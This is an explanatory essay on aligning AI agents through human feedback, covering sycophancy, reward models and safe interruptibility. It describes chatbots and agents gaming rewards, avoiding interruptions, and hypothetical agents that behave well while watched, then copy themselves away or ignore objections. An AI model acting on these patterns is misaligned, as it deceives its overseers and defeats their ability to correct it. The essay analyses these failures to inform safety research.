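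In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when user trials look good. The expert testers had noticed a problem that the ratings missed, so giving their judgement more weight is sensible, but it works only if the testers don't share the users' preferences.

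### Training for "love" reactions

Meta tested a similar reward and published figures in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

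Researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart from the user. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts. The researchers then trained three new versions with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

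| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. According to the paper's introduction, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both declined in its reported results.

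People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training made the chatbot say goodbye more often. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users had probably liked the conversations rather than the farewells, but the reward model could use either to predict hearts more accurately.

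With the weight on hearts lowered to 0.1, the researchers saw no repeated goodbyes and a smaller loss of helpfulness, but more than half of the increase in replies containing "bye" remained. This may be partly because each reward had its own set of prompts, so an unnecessary goodbye on a prompt scored for hearts didn't lower the helpfulness reward.

Adding each reply's scores for helpfulness and hearts might not be enough. Suppose a useful answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts, while a needless goodbye scores 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the answer totals 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38, but the goodbye totals 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. Han and colleagues suggest giving the hearts reward only to replies with high helpfulness scores. With a minimum of 0.4, the goodbye would get no hearts reward. They left this for future work, and it would work only if the model couldn't exploit the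 helpfulness score too.

The chatbot also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The study shows that the chatbot clearly exploited the reward model. It didn't measure whether the new tone was good for the people in those conversations, so it doesn't establish that users were rewarding something harmful to them.

### Learning to avoid interruptions

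When training penalises interventions, as in RLIF, an agent can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that don't lead to an intervention. The table-clearing robot might learn to take a guest's unfinished dinner only when the trainer is looking away, or to move too quickly for the trainer to reach the controls.

An agent may learn to avoid interruptions even without a penalty, because when interrupted it loses the reward it would otherwise have earned. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for bringing boxes in from outside. Half the time that the robot goes outside, it is raining and a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider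 the outside work more important.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of part of the task. When someone presses an interrupt button, a separate policy chooses the agent's actions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes:

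Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

In a simplified version of the warehouse, sorting is worth 0.6 and going outside earns nothing immediately. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced return is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is more than sorting. If interruptions force the robot back half the time, Sarsa values going outside at only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the robot stays indoors.

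Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. The proof assumes a finite task in which the agent can reach every situation from every other and tries every action infinitely often. To allow this exploration, the program must sometimes ignore an interruption, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, which would be hard to accept for an emergency stop on a physical robot.

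They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. Such methods include COACH and the algorithms Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that the definition doesn't extend naturally to groups of agents, because an agent may also learn from other agents' interruptions.

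The proof also assumes that the reward function is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. People who train a robot through takeovers often step in because the reward is missing something. If the reward leaves out the guest's dinner, a safely interruptible robot will let the trainer stop it, but it will reach for the dinner again the next time nobody intervenes. RLIF can't ignore interventions, because it learns from them.

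## Can feedback channels align learned behaviour?

A *feedback channel* is the whole path from an agent's behaviour, through what a person sees of it and how they respond, to the policy update. The claim that such a channel can align an agent with human wishes can mean any of three things, and good evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | What it means for the table-clearing robot | Where to test it |
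|---|---|---|
| Feedback can specify a task | The robot learns what people count as a properly cleared table | At tables like the ones people judged |
| Feedback can instil aims that hold in new situations | The robot spares a guest's unfinished dinner in a house no trainer has seen | In situations unlike those in training |
| Feedback can keep a highly capable agent correctable | The robot stops and changes when people object, even if it could prevent them from interfering | In situations where resistance would succeed |

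OpenAI's simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 human choices between clips, which is good evidence that feedback can specify a task. But the simulation contained no people the robot could hurt, and the robot had no way to stop the researchers from switching it off, so the experiment didn't test whether feedback can teach an agent to avoid harming people or resisting shutdown.

### The case for learning goals from feedback

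In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a research programme for using reward models to align agents. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They point out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning already copes with fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs.

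The programme also assumes that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, a computer may take impractically long to find a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, but it can check a proposed route quickly. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. If the agent also has to explain its answer, the person can judge the explanation, which is typically easier than writing one.

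Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. Their argument uses an imaginary list of every course of events in which a robot does nothing its owner would object to. A reward function could reward the robot every few steps if, and only if, events so far match an entry on the list. A robot that maximised this reward would behave acceptably. Nobody could write the list, so a reward model has to approximate it from feedback. The argument does not establish how much feedback this would take, or whether the model would score unfamiliar events correctly.

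People can correct a reward model's mistakes if they keep giving feedback. In an Atari experiment described by Leike and colleagues, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward rose during training, while the actual game score fell sharply. As with the endless Pong rallies described earlier, new comparisons can correct such an exploit if people recognise it.

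Supporters also value this research as a foundation for more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people judge an agent's behaviour. Those schemes still train agents on expensive human evaluations, so developers need the basic method to work first, and they can study its failures properly only once they have built it.

### When people cannot judge the work

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method's problems into tractable and fundamental ones. Better practice could fix tractable problems, such as careless answers or a camera view that leaves out part of the scene. Fundamental problems need a different method or additional safeguards. The paper classes people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental, citing a study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half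 of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

People also disagree. In three language-model projects, pairs of evaluators, or an evaluator and a researcher, gave the same answer 63% to 77% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% could mean that everybody wants the same thing and each person answers correctly 82% of the time, since

0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70.

If 82% of votes favour one behaviour, it could mean that everyone wants that behaviour and the other 18% of votes are mistakes. It could equally mean that nobody made a mistake and 18% of people want something else. Collecting more votes solves the problem if the minority votes are mistakes, but if people actually disagree, it only makes the model more certain of what the majority wants.

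Even people with identical wishes can mislead a reward model if they overlook something. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of behaviour, A and B. Evaluators always value A at 1. In 40% of cases they recognise that B is worth 10, but in the other 60% they overlook its merit and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher predicted reward, although B is worth at least 4 on average.

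Leike and colleagues propose extending people's judgement with *recursive reward modelling*. People first train an assistant on a task they can judge, such as summarising a plot or checking grammar. The assistant then helps them judge a harder task, such as writing a novel, and the agent they train on that task can help them judge an even harder one.

The assistant can also look for faults. Suppose an agent writes a program that should work for every input. A person can't try every input, but the assistant, a second agent, can search for one that makes the program fail. The person then only has to check whether that input causes a failure, and can reward the assistant for finding it.

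Leike and colleagues acknowledge that errors might accumulate from one assistant to the next. If each new assistant learns to detect 95% of the kinds of fault that the previous one could detect, about 77% (0.95⁵) remain detectable after five steps. If two assistants checked the work at every step and made independent mistakes, they would miss only 0.25% (0.05²) each time, and almost 99% would remain detectable after five steps. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same faults. The person also has to divide the evaluation into parts without leaving anything out, because the new agent may neglect or distort whatever nobody checks.

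Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that using AI to help with supervision is unlikely to be enough for the kind of AI that may succeed today's language models. Byrnes expects those systems to keep learning on their own, with reward functions written in code instead of ordinary language.

### Guiding complex work through small decisions

Recursive reward modelling helps people to judge finished work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, instead ask people what they want before the work begins. Someone who wants a website may not know which requirements to mention, and may be unable to check the code afterwards. Their system draws up the requirements as follows:

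1. A language model turns a short request into a tree of decisions. For example, interface design might branch into rules for what each page displays.
2. At the end of each branch, it asks the person to choose or rank a few options. The person can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. It summarises the answers, adds them to the person's earlier preferences and revises the rest of the tree.
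4. When it has covered every branch, a model writes the requirements document.

The researchers tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a reference document to represent what the user truly wanted. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played the user and consulted this document to answer questions. The score is the share of requirements in the reference document that also appeared in the system's document, as judged by a third model.

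| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Small decisions gave the best overall result with every model, but the gain varied. The 54% improvement in the paper's summary is for Gemini and compares small decisions with free conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. Compared with Gemini's coding tool, the improvement is 19%, and for Claude, it is less than 4%.

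The simulated users make these results less certain. Human annotators agreed with each other on 72% of 272 test questions. On those questions, DeepSeek-R1 matched their answer 68% of the time. The simulated user could also look up its preferences, whereas a real beginner may have no opinion until asked.

The only test with a real user involved one hired non-expert and ten cases, again with the requirements supplied. Scores rose as the person answered more questions. In one published exchange, the person answered "recommended" to two of three questions, which left those decisions to the system. Deferring may be sensible for technical details, but such answers contain little information about what the person wants.

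Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, using only the simulated user's reactions. Its reward was minus the share of "don't care" answers, so three of these in 20 answers gave −0.15. Training covered two of the document's five sections, and their scores rose from 0.606 to 0.628 and from 0.554 to 0.590. The average for the other three sections fell from 0.500 to 0.487. With GPT-5 writing the document, the average for these three rose slightly, from 0.606 to 0.614. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised the two averages to 0.518 and 0.640. Training on the user's reactions alone improved the questions for the sections used in training but had little consistent effect on the others.

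### Different goals can fit the same feedback

What an agent learns can carry over poorly even when every answer it receives is correct, because a limited set of answers fits many goals. Leike and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that what people want cannot be inferred from what they do without assumptions about how they make decisions.

The formula for comparisons illustrates this. Add a number β for how reliably a person chooses the clip they consider better:

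P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β(R₁ − R₂)).

Suppose that 88% of the time, people choose the robot that lowers a plate over the one that drops it. This fits a β of 1 with lowering the plate scoring 2 points higher, but it fits equally well with a β of −1 and dropping the plate scoring 2 points higher. The second explanation would mean that people want broken plates and usually choose the wrong clip. More answers of the same kind can't rule it out.

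A sensible developer would rule it out anyway by assuming that people mostly choose what they prefer. Leike and colleagues note that the reward becomes identifiable if people are fully rational and the agent can choose which tasks to observe, and that researchers can relax some of the assumptions about rationality. In practice, the difficulty comes from smaller errors that nobody has modelled, such as the false belief about a map in the earlier treasure example.

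An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are correct. Suppose the dish tub was grey in all 500 clips that people judged. The goals "put dishes in the dish tub" and "put dishes in the grey container" would then fit all 500 judgements equally well. In a house with a white dish tub and a grey laundry basket, the robot may carefully stack the plates in the laundry basket. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent is still competent, but it pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. Casper and colleagues class it as a fundamental problem because it can occur even if every reward in training was correct.

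An agent can learn to pursue the feedback itself. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an agent rewarded through a physical button and expects that it will generally come to want the button pressed. If the trainer presses it only when the tables are clean, a robot that wants clean tables and one that wants button presses will behave alike until they find a way to press the button themselves.

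Developers can separate some of these goals by varying the training situations. Ten clips with white, blue and wooden tubs might be more useful than another 500 with grey ones. But this requires someone to suspect that colour matters. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest training other agents to search for situations where the reward model fails, so people can review them and add them to the feedback.

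They also suggest that feedback may generalise better in an agent that already understands human concepts. For example, a robot that knows what laundry is may be less likely to settle on the colour grey. Language models start with much of this understanding because they learn from human writing before they receive feedback, while agents that learn mainly by trial and error have less of it.

### Rewards grounded in the world

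In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to become dominant. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They propose *grounded* rewards based on measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or the strength of a new material. Human reports can also be grounded. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

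A single measurement would be a poor goal for a general assistant, so one proposal is to let the user's feedback adjust the reward. The agent maximises a combination of measurements, while a separate process changes the combination to make the user more satisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

Suppose a user asks a health assistant to improve their fitness, and the reward is

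w × thousands of steps per day + (1 − w) × hours of sleep.

One plan gives the user 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, and another gives 9,000 steps and 8 hours. With w at 0.8, the first plan scores 12.2 and the second 8.8, so the assistant chooses the first. After a week of feeling tired, the user complains, and the program lowers w to 0.3. The scores become 7.7 and 8.3, so the assistant switches to the second plan.

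Silver and Sutton argue that this process could often correct a misaligned reward step by step. If an AI told to make paperclips began using up the whole world, they say, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it finished. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals. They acknowledge that the process doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

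Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience but thinks this plan would fail. One objection is that every measurement can be gamed. The assistant might attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker. If the counter then records 100,000 steps and the user sleeps for 8 hours, the reward with w at 0.3 is 35.6, far above that of either honest plan. Using the shaker beats both honest plans at every w above 0. With w at 0, only recorded sleep counts, and the assistant could drug the user to increase it.

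Adjusting the weights therefore doesn't help if every available combination rewards something harmful. Byrnes compares a space of a hundred adjustable weights to a "100-dimensional snake pit". The user would certainly complain about the paint shaker, and the program could then drop the step counter or add another measurement. But if the whole system ultimately maximises the user's satisfaction, a sufficiently capable agent might get good ratings by pressuring or deceiving the user.

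Byrnes gives examples of how particular measurements could go wrong, but they don't prove that every reward function is dangerous, and Byrnes thinks a safe one probably exists. The argument about a list of acceptable events also implies that one exists in principle, but its reward depends on everything the agent has done, so no weighted sum of step counts and sleep could reproduce it. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes in all of the agent's interactions with the user and the world, which could be much more flexible than a weighted sum. They don't specify how to train it to recognise the paint shaker as cheating.

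### Harm that comes before feedback

Correcting a reward afterwards is acceptable for a week of bad sleep, but not for a cooking robot that uses a poisonous ingredient. Leike and colleagues call such results unacceptable outcomes, and the agent has to learn to avoid them without ever causing one. They suggest several ways to obtain a judgement in advance:

- People can give feedback on imagined situations, perhaps in words, much as children learn about dangers from stories.
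- An agent that predicts the results of its plans can score them with the reward model before it acts.
- One part of the agent can write a readable plan for the user to approve, and another part can carry it out.
- A separate model can block dangerous actions.

Blocking an action can be safer than penalising it, because an agent may accept a penalty in return for a larger reward. If a robot loses 10 points for breaking a glass but earns an extra 12 for hurrying, it will hurry. But somebody has to know which actions to block. The other measures also depend on a person or a reward model recognising a danger that has not yet occurred, so the problem of generalisation remains.

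Long tasks make this harder. Silver and Sutton accept that people will by default have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents work independently for long periods, and Cursor expects rarer feedback on such work for the same reason. A user who approves an agent's plan in the morning and its result in the evening has given two judgements, though the agent may have taken 800 actions in between.

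Leike and colleagues consider it an advantage that people need to judge only the outcome, since reinforcement learning can identify which actions led to it. This helps the agent become competent. But if the agent emails confidential files to a stranger and a later report doesn't mention it, judging the report will not discourage that behaviour. Measurements taken during the work can reveal some of what the report omits, as long as somebody has thought to measure the right thing.

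### Correcting an agent that plans around its correctors

Developers today usually train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result. Cursor dealt with its coding agent's broken tool calls this way. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and expects it to work for quite a while. In a comment under the post, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would soon use it to fix the dishonesty of the language models of early 2025.

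Byrnes argues that the loop eventually fails because good planning includes preparing for obstacles. Somebody who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. If an agent has a goal that its developers didn't intend, and it can predict that they will switch it off when they notice, their intervention is another obstacle to plan around. It could behave well while they are watching and copy itself elsewhere when it gets the chance. Negative feedback after that would come too late. A less skilled agent might try this and get caught, but Byrnes expects that developers would then train away the visible symptoms and assume they had solved the problem.

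This requires an agent with a wrong goal, enough foresight to anticipate correction, and the means to prevent it. The agent need not hate anyone or value its own survival. One response is to give agents only short-term goals, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour, so that they have less reason to interfere with future corrections. Byrnes thinks this might reduce the danger but would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents useful. Silver and Sutton consider the slowness of the physical world a partial safeguard. An AI that needs drug trials or laboratory experiments to improve cannot do so overnight, which gives people more time to react.

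In an *assistance game*, a person and an agent both act to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a formal version in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent starts with a probability for each possible reward function and treats what the person does as evidence. An objection from the person therefore gives the agent information about its own goal, which is a reason for the agent to take the objection into account.

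Suppose the robot sees a half-eaten dinner and thinks there is an 80% chance that the guest has finished. Clearing the plate is worth 5 if so and −10 if not. If the robot takes it immediately, it can expect

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.

If the guest objects only when they want the food, a robot that reaches slowly and lets the guest stop it has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4, so allowing the correction is better by the robot's own standard.

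That advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% certainty, acting immediately is worth 4.85 and allowing a correction is worth 4.95. If guests who have finished stop the robot by mistake one time in ten, allowing a correction is worth only 0.99 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.46, so the robot does better by ignoring objections. This is reasonable if the 99% is accurate, but a robot made overconfident by misleading feedback would also ignore justified objections.

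The robot's starting probabilities also matter, as Leike and colleagues point out. If it initially assigns zero probability to people caring about cold food, Bayes' rule will keep that probability at zero however often the guest protests. An assistance game also assumes an agent that treats feedback as evidence about what people want, whereas current training methods use reinforcement learning, which only makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can reward an agent for accepting corrections, but they then need it to keep accepting them when it could successfully resist.

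Observing an agent's behaviour is a poor way to find out whether it would resist correction. An agent that accepts correction and one that is waiting for a better opportunity to resist may behave identically in every test that developers can safely run, and more feedback on that behaviour would not distinguish them. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend combining feedback with other safety measures that fail in different ways. One candidate is examining the model's internal activity. But they warn that measures with different weaknesses may be hard to find, because many of the problems with human feedback also affect other methods.
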